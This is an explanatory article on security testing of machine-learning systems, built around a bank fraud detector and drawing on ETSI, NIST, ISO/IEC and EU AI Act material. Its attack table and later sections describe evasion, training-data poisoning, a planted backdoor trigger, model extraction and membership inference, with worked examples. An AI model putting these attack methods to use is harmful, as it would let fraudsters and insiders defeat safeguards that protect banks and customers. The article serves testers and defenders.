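# Security testing of AI systems: which properties to test, and how decision trees, neural networks and ensembles differ

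## What security testing of an AI system involves

Security testing of an AI system looks for ways an attacker could make the system answer wrongly, leak information or stop working. It grew out of ordinary software testing and keeps much of the vocabulary, but the core of an AI system is a model rather than instructions that somebody wrote. A model is a mathematical function whose numbers a computer has fitted to examples (the training data). Banks use models to block stolen-card payments and mail providers use them to filter spam, so fraudsters and spammers have a reason to fool them.

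Many of the common terms come from the standards bodies ETSI (the European Telecommunications Standards Institute) and NIST (the US National Institute of Standards and Technology). When ETSI (2026) released EN 304 223, which sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems, it said that AI poses a different cybersecurity challenge from traditional software. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Security Testing of AI* (2024) sets out methods for finding the weaknesses that such requirements are meant to prevent.

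A simple fraud detector at a bank might read two inputs for each payment, the amount and the age of the account, both scaled from 0 to 1. Suppose a thief makes a payment with amount 0.8 and age 0.3, a large sum from a fairly new account, and the detector correctly flags it as fraud. Real detectors read many more inputs, but with only two, each payment can be plotted as a point on a graph, and the detector's behaviour can be drawn as a boundary that separates the flagged points from the rest.

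### The parts of a test

A security test starts with assumptions about the attacker. NIST (2025) classifies attacks on machine learning partly by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. An attacker may control some of the training data, the stored model, the source code, or the inputs at the time of use. A weaker attacker has only query access, the ability to send inputs and read the answers.

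The thief wants his payment to go through. Suppose he can change each input by at most 0.1, by trimming the amount or switching to a slightly older stolen account. The perturbation set is the collection of payments he can reach, which here fill a small square around the point (0.8, 0.3). Every test result depends on this assumed limit, so a detector that withstands changes of up to 0.1 may fail when the thief can make changes of up to 0.3.

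The tester then needs test cases, which ETSI describes as the data fed to the model to expose a vulnerability. A payment with amount 0.72 and age 0.38 is one candidate from the thief's square. Testers find promising candidates by making random changes, searching systematically, or calculating from the model's internals. ETSI also warns that the tester must make sure nobody has designed the system to recognise the test inputs and bypass its normal operation, since a pass would then be worthless.

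The test oracle is the rule that decides whether a test has passed or failed. For the thief's payment, the test passes if the detector still flags the changed version, because the payment remains a theft whatever its amount. For a photograph, the answer should stay the same because the tester keeps the change too small to warrant a new one. Neither argument covers every case. For example, a tester who shifts an honest customer's payment by 0.1 may not know the right answer.

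Finally, testers need a rule for when to stop, because the square contains more payments than anyone could try. Testers of ordinary software often stop once their tests have exercised enough of the code. For learned models, ETSI recommends the more direct approach of setting a robustness goal before testing begins and measuring whether the model meets it. Coverage measures exist for neural networks too, but ETSI advises against relying on them alone.

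### Why AI needs different tests

Anyone who has tested a payment program will recognise those parts. ETSI gives four reasons why AI nevertheless calls for its own methods.

Security testing of an AI system has to cover the data as well as the code, because the system's behaviour comes from data. If an insider relabels a few hundred old frauds as honest payments, a bank's next fraud detector may draw the boundary between the two in a different place. A code review would find nothing, because the code has not changed. Sherin, Khan and Iqbal (2019), in *A Systematic Mapping Study on Testing of Machine Learning Programs*, likewise observed that a small change in the training data can significantly influence behaviour.

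Learned models also differ from written programs in structure. Sherin and colleagues pointed out that they lack the control flow of a traditional program, the branches and loops that a tester would normally work through. ETSI's *AI Testing; Test Methodology and Test Specification for ML-based Systems* (2025) states that a model's code is generic and fairly simple, but its fitted numbers interact in ways that people usually cannot follow, and testers can hardly examine them systematically. This describes neural networks well but not small decision trees, which consist entirely of branches that a tester can work through.

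Some AI systems keep learning after release, so their security can degrade in use. A bank's detector, for example, can give the same payment one answer in March and another in June. Freezing the detector after training avoids this drift, but each retraining produces a new model, and the old test results don't apply to it.

The correct answer is also often unknown. A bank, for example, uses a fraud detector because it does not already know which payments are fraudulent. The tester can partly work around this by comparing answers with one another instead of with the truth, as the oracle for the thief's payment does.

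Models draw statistical conclusions from examples, so some errors are unavoidable, and ETSI's 2025 report warns that one failed case does not by itself indicate a fault. This advice is sound for errors that occur by chance but weaker against an attacker, who chooses payments deliberately. Once the thief has found one version of a payment that gets through, he can send it repeatedly, however rare such payments are among honest customers.

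### How each algorithm family produces an answer

An algorithm family is a group of models built the same way. Families differ in how they turn an input such as (0.8, 0.3) into an output such as "fraud", and this determines which tests will work.

A linear model multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds the results and compares the total with a threshold. Suppose the weights are 2 for amount and −1 for age, and the threshold is 0.7. The payment scores 2 × 0.8 − 0.3 = 1.3, which is above the threshold, so the model flags it. On a graph of amount against age, the boundary between flagged and unflagged payments is a straight line.

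A decision tree classifies an input through a sequence of yes-or-no tests. For example, it might label a transaction as fraud if the amount is above 0.5 and the account age is below 0.35. On a plot of these two features, the tree's boundaries are horizontal and vertical lines that divide the plot into rectangles, each with one answer.

The changed payment has an amount of 0.72 and an age of 0.38. The linear model scores it 1.44 − 0.38 = 1.06 and still flags it, so the test passes. The tree lets it through because the age is no longer below 0.35, so the test fails. The models differ here even though they gave the same result for the original payment, which shows why test results for one model do not carry over to another. The example does not show that trees are weaker in general, since a tree with an age threshold of 0.5 would have passed.

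A random forest is a collection of decision trees. Training builds each tree from a random sample of the data and usually considers only a random selection of the inputs at each question, so the trees differ. The forest's output is the majority vote of its trees. If 70 out of 100 trees classify a payment as fraud, the forest flags it, and the thief has to change 20 of those votes to reach a tie.

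Boosted trees are also a collection of trees, but training builds them one after another, each to correct the errors that the earlier ones leave. Each tree outputs a number, positive for fraud and negative for honest, and the model adds the numbers. A total above zero means fraud, so a transaction with outputs of 0.5, 0.3 and −0.1, which add up to 0.7, is classified as fraud. A few trees with large outputs can outweigh many trees with small ones, which cannot happen in a plain vote. Forests and boosted trees are both ensembles, which are systems that combine the outputs of several models.

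A neural network passes the inputs through layers of units called neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum, as a linear model does, and then applies a simple nonlinear function to the result, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. One neuron might compute amount minus age, which is 0.5 for the payment, while another computes age minus amount, gets −0.5 and outputs 0. Later layers combine these outputs into a score. With enough neurons, the boundary can take almost any shape. A small change in an input usually changes the score slightly, so someone with access to the network's internals can calculate which change will lower the score fastest. This calculation doesn't work on a decision tree, because its output stays constant as an input changes and then jumps.

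Current language models are large neural networks that work on text. A model splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it and repeats. A bank might give the model a written description of a payment and ask for an opinion. The input is then prose, so testers can't define similar inputs simply by varying numbers within a small range. If the system picks tokens partly at random, the same description can also produce different answers.

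ETSI's 2025 report rates linear models and decision trees as relatively comprehensible, and neural networks as barely comprehensible or incomprehensible. A single small tree is clearly easy to understand, but a forest of several hundred trees is harder, because a person can read each tree and still not see what their combined vote will be.

### Attacks and access

Five kinds of attack recur in the literature.

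| Attack | What the attacker does | Against the fraud detector |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Changes an input at the time of use so that the trained model answers wrongly | The thief trims the amount until the flag disappears |
| Poisoning | Alters training data so that the trained model misbehaves | An insider relabels old frauds as honest payments |
| Backdoor | Plants hidden behaviour, during training or by altering the model, that a chosen trigger switches on | Any payment with an amount of exactly 0.777 goes through |
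| Model extraction | Copies a model's behaviour, or learns its internal details, by sending it queries | The thief reconstructs the boundary from accepted and refused payments |
| Membership inference | Works out whether a particular record was in the training data | An outsider learns that the bank trained the detector on a certain customer's payment |

An input that succeeds in evasion is called an adversarial example. The other terms vary in meaning. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Problem Statement* (2025) uses "poisoning" broadly, to include interference with the learning algorithm and replacement of the whole model, so a tester who reads that a supplier has "tested for poisoning" should ask which sense the supplier meant.

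Security tests also differ in how much access the tester has to the model. White-box testing uses the model's internals, and black-box testing uses only its inputs and outputs. ETSI describes the corresponding attacks as full-knowledge and zero-knowledge, with partial knowledge in between. White-box tests are worth running even when attackers are unlikely to see the model's internals, mainly because they probe the system against a worst-case attacker, according to NIST. Keeping the model secret also protects it less than it might seem, because an attacker can train a substitute model, craft adversarial examples on it and try them on the real one.

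Real attackers often use cruder methods. NIST recounts that the face-recognition service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its identity checks in the second half of 2020, in which people used masks, deepfakes or pictures of somebody else. In a later case, according to US prosecutors, a man used wigs to get fake driving licences verified as part of a $2.5 million unemployment fraud. These methods require no calculus, and a tester who tries only small, carefully computed changes can miss them.

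### The model and the system around it

Software between the customer and the model collects the payment data and scales it to between 0 and 1. Other software then uses the model's score to block the payment, prompt a phone call or do nothing. ETSI's 2025 report says testers should examine the model together with these parts.

If the scaling step misreads a foreign currency, a payment that should reach the model as 0.8 arrives as 0.08. The model may be right to pass a payment of 0.08, but the thief still gets the money, and no test of the model will reveal the problem. Conversely, a model may fail on some payments above 0.7 without harm if a later rule sends every payment of that size to a member of staff.

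The system around the model also affects how hard an attack is. NIST reports that recent black-box methods can evade classifiers with typically fewer than 1,000 queries. A tester can easily run that many on a local copy of the model, but a thief attacking the bank would have to attempt hundreds of payments, and a limit on failed attempts per card might stop him early. An interface that returned the exact score with each refusal would make the attack easier, because he could see whether each change brought him closer to approval.

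Testing the model alone may not show whether the whole system fails. NIST describes a study by Apruzzese and colleagues of a commercial detector of phishing web pages, an ensemble that sends pages it classifies with low confidence to human analysts. Among 4,600 such pages, the researchers identified 100 adversarial examples. A test oracle that required the model to classify these examples firmly as phishing would count all 100 as failures, but whether the system failed depended on what the analysts did next.

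Testing the whole system is not enough, because a system test is slow, it seldom reveals which part went wrong, and a limit on attempts can hide a weak model until somebody removes the limit. Tests of the model alone can run through millions of inputs and sometimes yield a proof. Published guidance does not connect the two kinds of test well. ETSI's 2024 report says that testers need to check how the model works with other components, but places such integration tests outside its scope. NIST leaves attacks on the platform beneath the model to traditional cybersecurity. Each boundary is reasonable for its document, but a bank that followed only these two documents would have no instructions for testing the currency conversion.

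## Choosing which properties to test

A bank cannot test its fraud detector for everything that might go wrong, so the tester first has to decide which properties matter. Researchers and standards bodies have published several lists of properties. The lists overlap, but the same property appears under different headings, and one word sometimes means two different things. A tester who uses only one list can miss an attack they would have thought of using another.

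### Lists of qualities

An influential list of properties comes from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis et al., 2004), which divides dependability into availability (readiness to give correct service), reliability (continuing to give it), safety (no catastrophic consequences), integrity (no improper alterations) and maintainability (ease of repair and modification). The paper defines security as the combination of availability, integrity and confidentiality. It treats robustness as a secondary property, defined as dependability when faults come from outside the system.

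They also explained that a fault from outside does harm only if the system already contains an internal fault that lets it in, which they called a vulnerability. When the decision tree passes the thief's changed payment of 0.72 and 0.38, that payment is the outside fault and the age threshold of 0.35 is the vulnerability. A tester can look for outside faults by trying payments, or for vulnerabilities by reading the tree's thresholds.

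The international standard ISO/IEC 25059, *Quality model for AI systems* (2023), extends the general ISO/IEC list of software qualities to AI. It makes robustness part of reliability and defines robustness as the degree to which a system keeps its level of correctness "under any circumstances", with adversarial inputs among the examples. By that definition, a thief who gets a fraudulent payment past the detector has exposed a reliability problem. Under security, the standard adds intervenability, which is how well an operator can intervene in time to prevent harm. A bank has it if staff can send all large payments to manual review within minutes of noticing that the detector has gone wrong, whatever the cause.

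Because robustness falls outside the security heading, a team that read only that heading could skip testing for evasion, the attack the thief is most likely to try. Testers also can't test a detector under "any circumstances", as the definition requires. The definition becomes usable only when they replace that phrase with a perturbation set, such as the thief's changes of up to 0.1.

The second edition is still a draft. CEN's *Quality models for AI systems* (2025), the European listing of the draft, schedules voting to close on 12 March 2026 and publication for 18 July 2027. ISO/IEC's page for *Quality models for AI systems* still listed it as under development in June 2026. The draft adds a quality model for AI services and an entry for environmental sustainability, but keeps robustness and intervenability under the same headings as before. Its security heading also includes resistance,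 which ISO and IEC define elsewhere as the ability to keep operating under attack, so a tester could reasonably classify the thief's payment in two places.

ETSI's *Test Methodology and Test Specification for ML-based Systems* (2025) lists seven criteria: model relevance (whether the model suits its task), correctness, robustness, avoidance of unwanted bias, information security, safeguards against exploitation, and explainability. It also bases a broader idea, "security from vulnerabilities", on three pillars.

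- Model behaviour covers correctness, robustness and avoidance of bias.
- Information security covers private data, the secrecy and integrity of the model, and the machines that run it.
- Safeguards against exploitation are defences around the model, such as input checks, limits on load, monitoring for odd patterns, and outputs that give away less detail.

Model relevance and explainability are not among the pillars. ETSI leaves both to the judgement of people who know the model and its purpose.

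The pillars are useful because they make the tester look beyond the model. But a safeguard is meant to protect a property, and a tester who checks only that it exists learns little about how well it works. If the bank allows five failed attempts per card, the useful test is to compare how many stolen payments get through with the limit on and with it off.

ETSI also uses "robustness" broadly, to cover attacks, noise, changes in the data, and whether the developer's tuning reliably finds good settings for training. The reliability of tuning matters to whoever trains the next detector, but the bank can learn little from it about the detector already in use. When a supplier reports that a model is "robust", the bank needs to know which disturbance the supplier means.

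### Lists of attacks

Security researchers have tended to start from the attacker instead. Barreno, Nelson, Joseph and colleagues (2010), in *The Security of Machine Learning*, sorted attacks on learning systems by three questions:

- Does the attacker influence the training data (a causative attack), or only exploit the finished model (an exploratory one)?
- Does he want harmful items to get through (an integrity attack), or does he want so many wrong answers that the system becomes useless (an availability attack)?
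- Is he interested in one particular item (a targeted attack) or in a whole class of them (an indiscriminate one)?

Two possible answers to each question give eight classes. The thief with his one payment is running an exploratory, targeted integrity attack.

The scheme helps testers find attacks they would not otherwise think of. In a causative availability attack, for example, an insider could relabel thousands of honest payments as fraud. The next detector, trained on those labels, would block so many customers that the bank would switch it off. Every fraud would then go through without anyone having to evade the detector.

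For ISO and IEC, "availability" means that a system is up and people can use it when they need it. The bank's detector in that example would pass a test of this, since it answers every request promptly. But its answers have become worthless, so it is unavailable in a second sense. A tester who measures only response times will miss the attack, so the same test should also measure the share of honest payments that the detector blocks.

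NIST's 2025 taxonomy lists three goals for attacks on models that classify or predict: availability breakdown, integrity violation and privacy compromise. Barreno's two kinds of violation do not include privacy compromise, a category that a tester needs to cover membership inference and model extraction. For generative models, NIST adds misuse enablement, in which an attacker gets around the owner's restrictions on the system's use. Misuse enablement is a main concern for a language model but has no real counterpart in a fraud detector, which can only flag a payment or pass it.

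Lists of attacks cover deliberate harm but leave out the ordinary failures that a list of qualities would include, such as a detector that goes wrong every December because people buy more presents. The bank needs a list of qualities to find the properties to test and a list of attacks to find out who might attack them.

### The two meanings of integrity

"Integrity" causes the most confusion. Avizienis and colleagues, and ETSI in its information-security pillar, use it for artefact integrity, meaning that nobody has altered the training data or the stored model without authorization. Barreno and colleagues and NIST use it for output integrity, meaning that an attacker cannot make the system give a wrong answer of their choosing. A supplier who promises "model integrity" could mean either, and testing one does not replace testing the other.

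A model's output integrity can fail while its artefact integrity is intact. Suppose the bank trains its decision tree and computes a hash of the file, a short string of characters that changes if anybody alters the file. The bank signs the hash with a secret key, and the payment server checks the signature whenever it loads the model. The signature is valid when the server loads the tree, but the tree still lets the thief's changed payment through, even though nobody has altered the file.

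A tree can also fail the signature check and still resist the thief. Suppose a technician raises the tree's age threshold from 0.35 to 0.5 without permission. The signature check now fails, but the new tree would flag every payment the thief can reach, because his changes of up to 0.1 cannot take the account age above 0.4. The failed check does not show whether the change helps or hinders the thief, but the bank should still reject the file because the next unauthorised change might help him.

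A signature also protects the model only against changes made after signing. If an insider relabels old frauds as legitimate before training begins, the bank will unknowingly train and sign a poisoned model, and the signature will pass every later check.

ETSI's annexes mostly keep the two meanings apart, covering hashes and checksums for stored models in one annex and evasion in another. However, ETSI also lists hashes and digital signatures on input data as countermeasures to evasion. These can stop someone who intercepts a customer's payment and changes it on the way to the bank, but not a thief who writes the payment himself, because his message reaches the bank unchanged.

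### When correctness, bias and explainability are security matters

ETSI counts correctness and bias as parts of security, arguing that attackers can exploit frequent mistakes and that bias can reveal patterns for them to target. This is true of some mistakes and biases, but not all. A practical way to tell which failures are security problems is to ask whether an attacker could cause or choose the failure, and gain something or do harm by it.

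The first property is correctness. Suppose the detector misses 3 frauds in every 100. If nobody can predict which ones it will miss, the bank has a steady cost and can decide whether to pay for a better model. But the tree in the fraud example never flags a payment with an amount of 0.5 or less. If that rule accounts for the misses, a thief who works it out can send only payments of 0.49, and the detector will miss all of them. The miss rate on past data is 3% in both cases, so the tester has to check which frauds the detector misses as well as how many.

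ETSI cautions that accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, can mislead when one class is rare. If 1 payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, a detector that flags nothing is 99.9% accurate, but its recall, the share of frauds it flags, is zero.

Similarly, some kinds of bias are security weaknesses and others are not. If the detector catches 95% of frauds on domestic accounts and 70% on foreign ones, thieves have a reason to use foreign accounts, so the gap is a security weakness. If the detector instead blocks honest foreign customers more often than honest domestic ones, it treats them unfairly and perhaps unlawfully, but no attacker benefits. That failure deserves a separate test, probably by a different team. ETSI's pillar does not make this distinction, so a bank could present a fairness audit as evidence of security even if the audit did not measure which frauds get through.

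Explainability can help both the bank and the thief. An analyst who sees that the detector passed a payment because the account age was 0.38, just over the threshold, may decide to hold it. If the bank relies on analysts to catch the detector's mistakes, the explanations they use are part of its defence and need testing. But a thief who learns that his payment was declined because the account is too new knows what to change next. When an honest customer asks why the bank refused a payment last month, a clear answer is a matter of fairness rather than security.

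### What the AI Act and EN 304 223 require

Some properties need testing because a law or standard requires them. Article 15 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to maintain it throughout the system's life. Providers must also state the accuracy levels, and the metrics used to measure them, in the instructions for use.

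For robustness, the article requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, for example through backups. If a system keeps learning after release, its developers must limit the risk that biased outputs are used as inputs for later learning. For cybersecurity, the system must resist outsiders who try to alter its use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers need measures against the poisoning of data or pre-trained components, adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model.

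Because Article 15 covers a system's outputs, a provider that shows only that the stored model carries a valid signature has not dealt with an outsider who steers its answers. The article also puts adversarial examples under cybersecurity, whereas ISO and IEC put them under robustness, which they treat as part of reliability. A provider that organises its tests by the ISO/IEC list will therefore have to move some results to another heading when it documents its compliance with the Act. The article sets no numerical requirements for any of this.

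No provider has to comply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the Act, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and biometrics, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside products already covered by their own safety laws. The original general date was 2 August 2026.

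Even then, a bank's fraud detector may not be covered, though its credit-scoring model would be. The Act's 2024 list of high-risk uses includes systems that score people's creditworthiness but makes an exception for systems that detect financial fraud.

ETSI's standard EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems*, applies to AI systems much more generally, but compliance is mandatory only where a law or contract requires it. ETSI adopted the standard on 8 December 2025. Its testing provisions include both requirements, marked "shall", and recommendations, marked "should".

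| | What ETSI asks |
|---|---|
| Shall | Developers test every model, application and system as part of a security assessment before they release it |
| Shall | Operators, the organisations that put the system to use, test it before deployment, with the developers' support |
| Shall | Developers and operators who intend to use an already released model run its evaluations again |
| Should | Both use independent security testers with skills relevant to the system |
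| Should | Developers pass their findings on to operators |
| Should | Developers check that outputs do not let people reverse-engineer private parts of the model or its training data, or gain unintended influence over the system |
| Should | Developers treat a major update as a new version and test it again |

So if the bank buys its detector, it has to test the system itself rather than just file the supplier's test report. But ETSI prescribes neither a method nor a pass mark in these provisions, so a very weak test could satisfy the wording. Elsewhere, the standard requires developers and operators to design systems to withstand adversarial attacks, unexpected inputs and system failure, which gives the tester three things to look for. The bank must still decide how large an attack the system should withstand.

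### Learning types and algorithm families

ETSI's testing report gives much more practical detail. Its annexes contain tables of things that can go wrong, with ways to detect and counter each one. The tables are sorted by learning type: supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples; unsupervised learning, in which it finds patterns without labels; and reinforcement learning, in which it learns from rewards by trial and error.

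This division is sensible for some problems. For instance, only a reinforcement learner has a reward signal that an attacker can tamper with. But the division doesn't help a tester tell a decision tree from a neural network. The bank can train either one on the same payments with the same "fraud" and "honest" labels, so both are supervised learners and appear in the same row of every table.

The advice in that row may suit only one of them. To counter evasion, ETSI suggests obscuring the output so that attackers cannot infer gradient information (how the score responds to small changes in the inputs). This might slow down an attack on a neural network, but a tree has no useful gradient to hide. The thief only has to find out which side of 0.35 an account age falls on. ETSI also recommends dropout for all three learning types, although dropout usually means switching off random neurons during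 training, and a decision tree has none.

The annexes are therefore useful for finding possible causes of failure but are a poor guide to test methods. Once the tester knows which property to examine, the algorithm family determines how to examine it.

### A procedure for choosing

The lists become manageable if the tester starts from what the bank could lose and goes through six steps in order:

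1. **Asset.** What is worth protecting? It may be money, customer records, the model itself or the bank's ability to process payments.
2. **Attacker.** Who would go after it, and what can that person see, change and afford?
3. **Harm.** What happens if the attacker succeeds, and how much would it cost?
4. **Property.** Which property, if it held, would prevent that harm?
5. **Measure.** What number would show how well it holds?
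6. **Pass mark.** What value of that number would keep the harm at a level the bank can accept?

The property comes fourth because a tester who starts with it is likely to pick whatever is easiest to measure, and usually ends up reporting on accuracy. For the fifth step, ISO and IEC have a companion document with measures for the qualities in 25059, and a working group has drafted a replacement, *Measurement and guidance for quality evaluation of AI systems*. The bank has to supply the sixth step, because only the bank knows what losses it can accept.

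The steps might go like this for the fraud detector, using invented figures. The asset is the money in customers' accounts. The attacker is a thief who cannot see inside the model but can change each input by up to 0.1. Suppose thieves attempt 10,000 payments a month with stolen cards, averaging €400 each, and the bank can bear losses of €200,000 a month. The bank can then tolerate 500 successful thefts a month, or 5% of the attempts.

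Output integrity is the property that would prevent the harm. A suitable measure is robust accuracy on known frauds, which is the share that the detector flags both in their original form and in every version the thief could produce. Given the bank's limit, the pass mark is 95%.

Suppose the detector flags 97% of the frauds in their original form. From an ordinary test, we would predict 300 missed payments and a loss of €120,000, well within the limit. But if robust accuracy is only 88%, thieves who adapt could get 1,200 payments through and take €480,000, which is over the limit, so the detector fails.

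The 95% mark is based on the assumption that every thief finds a successful change whenever one exists. That is pessimistic, particularly if the bank limits failed attempts on each card. The bank could accept a lower mark because of that limit, but it would then have to test the limit too.

The tester also needs a limit on blocked honest payments, because a detector that flags every payment would score 100% on this test. The bank might require the detector to block no more than 1 honest payment in 200. Meeting one requirement can make the other harder to meet, and ISO/IEC note that there can be a trade-off between robustness and correctness. It is better for the bank to set both numbers before testing than to decide afterwards which one to relax.

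For the insider, the steps lead to a different property, artefact integrity. The asset is the training data, the attacker is an analyst with permission to edit labels, and the harm is that the next detector ignores some type of fraud. A signature on the finished model would not help, so the tester might plant 200 false labels in a copy of the data and count how many the bank's checks find. For an outsider who wants to know whether a certain customer's payment was in the training data, the property is confidentiality, and the tester measures how much better than chance the outsider can guess.

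Under this procedure, the tester can also leave a property out of security testing if no attacker gains from its failure and no law or contract requires the test. The team responsible for quality or fairness can test it instead. The tester should write down the reason, since it may no longer hold if the detector is put to a new use.

The first four steps are the same whether the detector is a decision tree or a neural network. The tester can also use the same measure, robust accuracy, for both. The tester can often calculate it exactly for a small tree, but may only be able to get a bound for a large network.

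| Property | Question for the fraud detector | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | How often is it right about payments as they arrive? | Share of frauds flagged, and share of honest payments blocked |
| Reliability | How rarely does it fail in normal use? | Failures per million payments over a stated period |
| Robustness | Does the answer hold when inputs or conditions change? | Robustness radius (the smallest change that alters the answer), or robust accuracy |
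| Output integrity | Can a thief get a fraud through by changing it? | Robust accuracy on known frauds, and attempts needed for a success |
| Artefact integrity | Has anybody altered the data or the model without authority? | Share of planted alterations that the checks find |
| Confidentiality | Can an outsider identify training records or copy the model? | Success compared with guessing, and agreement between the copy and the original |
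| Availability | Does the bank get usable answers in time, even during an attack? | Share of payments answered within the time limit, and rise in honest payments blocked |
| Intervenability | Can staff step in before the damage spreads? | Minutes from the first alarm to manual review |
| Avoidance of bias, if a thief could exploit it | Does the detector miss more fraud on some accounts than on others? | Largest gap between groups in the share of frauds flagged |
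| Explainability, if staff rely on it | Can an analyst tell from the explanation that an answer is wrong? | Share of planted wrong answers that analysts catch |

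## Measuring reliability and robustness

Once the bank has chosen which properties to test, the tester has to measure them. The tester measures reliability on the payments that arrive in normal use, and robustness on payments that somebody or something has changed.

### Reliability as a failure rate

Testers can measure reliability as a failure rate, which is the probability that the model answers the next input wrongly. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, define it as a total over all possible inputs:

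failure rate = Σ p(x) × w(x)

Here p(x) is the probability that x is the next input, and w(x) is 1 if the model gets x wrong and 0 otherwise. The probabilities p(x) make up the operational profile, which describes how people use the system.

A tester who only counts failures leaves out p(x). Suppose the tester runs 100 domestic and 100 foreign payments, and the detector gets 1 domestic and 20 foreign payments wrong, a failure rate of 10.5%. If 98% of the bank's payments are domestic, the failure rate in use is 0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 20%, or about 1.4%. At a bank where 60% of payments are foreign, the same detector would fail 12.4% of the time.

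For this reason, ETSI's 2025 report recommends weighting each test case by its probability of occurrence. The tester divides the total weight of the failed cases by the total weight of all cases. ETSI gives the same advice for combinatorial testing, in which testers try combinations of conditions (such as each country with each type of card) equally often, however rare some are.

The hard part is finding the weights. Zhao and colleagues tried this on a problem with two inputs between 0 and 1, like the fraud detector's. They divided the square of possible inputs into 250 × 250 cells and estimated how often inputs fall in each cell and how often the model errs there. They then multiplied the two estimates for each cell and added up the results. This assumes that the dataset reflects real use, and they acknowledge that people often collect training data in balanced proportions instead. Where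 a cell contained no data, they took the model's own majority answer as correct, so a cell in which the model is always wrong would appear to have no errors. The method also scales badly, because two inputs give 62,500 cells and three would give more than 15 million.

### What a test without failures supports

Suppose the tester draws n payments at random from normal use and the detector gets them all right. The failure rate may still not be zero. If it is p, the chance of n right answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

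(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step uses the fact that ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. So 3,000 tests without a failure support a failure rate below about 0.1%, and supporting a rate below 0.01% would take about 30,000. A single failure raises the upper limit on the failure rate to about 4.7/n, or 0.16% for 3,000 tests.

The calculation requires the tests to be independent and drawn in the same proportions as in normal use. If 30 customers each make the same purchase 100 times, the tester has 3,000 payments but little more than 30 independent tests, and the limit is closer to 10%. The count of tests also starts again from zero after the model is retrained.

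### Why the failure rate says little about an attacker

Even with a failure rate of 0.1%, an attacker who can try many times will probably find a failure. The chance that at least one of 1,000 independent random tries finds one is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. With 3,000 tries it is 95%.

A thief who searches deliberately may need far fewer attempts. The example decision tree flags large payments only from accounts with an age below 0.35, so a thief who starts from (0.8, 0.3) and switches to the oldest account he can get, with an age of 0.4, succeeds on his first attempt.

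The tree could still pass 3,000 random tests. If 1 payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, those tests contain about three frauds, and perhaps none from an account aged between 0.35 and 0.4. Testing on 3,000 known frauds instead would help, but would only cover the ways past thieves behaved. Weighting the tests by how often each kind of payment occurs also makes rare payments count for little, and the next thief may choose those. To test against an attacker, the tester needs a measure that doesn't depend on how common an input is.

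### Robustness radius and robust accuracy

Let g(x) be the model's answer to an input x, and d(x, x′) the distance between x and a changed version x′. The robustness radius, the smallest change that alters the answer, is then:

radius(x) = min { d(x, x′) : g(x′) ≠ g(x) }

For the tree and the payment (0.8, 0.3), the radius is 0.05, because raising the age from 0.3 to 0.35 is the smallest change that removes the flag.

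Robust accuracy applies to a whole test set. If A(x) is the perturbation set of x and y is its correct answer, then:

robust accuracy = share of test inputs for which g(x′) = y for every x′ in A(x)

Robust accuracy cannot exceed ordinary accuracy, because A(x) includes x itself. When A(x) contains every version of x changed by at most ε, robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the model gets right and whose radius is greater than ε.

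The requirement for correct answers matters because a useless detector that flags every payment has an infinite radius everywhere. An average radius can also mislead. If half the frauds have a radius of 0.4 and half have a radius of 0.02, the average is 0.21, but a thief who can make changes of 0.1 gets half the frauds through.

### What attacks and proofs can show

In principle, measuring robust accuracy requires checking every allowed version of every input. Testers usually estimate it by attacking each input and counting the ones that withstand the attack. This gives an upper bound, because a better attack might succeed on some of those inputs. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that no allowed change to an input alters the answer. It gives a lower bound, because some inputs it cannot prove safe may still be safe.

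Suppose a detector correctly flags 100 known frauds. An attack gets 12 of them through, a verifier proves 70 safe, and the other 18 remain unresolved. Robust accuracy is then between 70% and 88%. If the bank requires 95%, the attack alone shows that the detector fails. To pass it, the tester would need proofs for at least 95 frauds.

The upper bound from a single attack can be far above the true robust accuracy. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tested TabNet, a neural network for tabular data, on distinguishing ordinary network traffic from that of hijacked computers. TabNet was 96.1% accurate, and an attack based on the network's internals left that figure unchanged. But when *TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) combined this attack with a search through many candidate records, robust accuracy fell to zero.

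### Choosing the perturbation set

For images, researchers usually limit the distance between the original and the changed version. Three distances are common, and each allows a different kind of change. The last column shows each distance for the change from (0.8, 0.3) to (0.72, 0.38).

| Distance | What it measures | What a small limit allows in an image | Size of the example change |
|---|---|---|---|
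| L0 | Number of values changed | Any change to a few pixels | 2 |
| L2 | Straight-line distance | A modest total change, spread out or concentrated | About 0.11 |
| L∞ | Largest change to any one value | A slight change to every pixel | 0.08 |

A small distance keeps a picture looking the same to a person, but in a table of payments a small change may be impossible and a large one may be easy. Simonetto and colleagues therefore add a second condition, that the changed record must be one that could exist. They use four kinds of rule:

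- Some fields are fixed. A loan applicant cannot alter the values that the lender assigns.
- Fields have limits. A network packet, for example, may be at most 1,500 bytes long.
- Fields have types, so a count must be a whole number.
- Fields depend on one another. The hostname in a web address cannot be longer than the whole address. *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (2023) gives an example from credit data, where a rule links a person's number of open accounts to their total number of accounts.

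Dependent fields are easy to overlook because the system may calculate some of them itself. If the fraud detector also used the ratio of each payment to the customer's average, a thief who reduced the amount would change the ratio too. A test that changed the amount but not the ratio would test the model on an input it could never receive.

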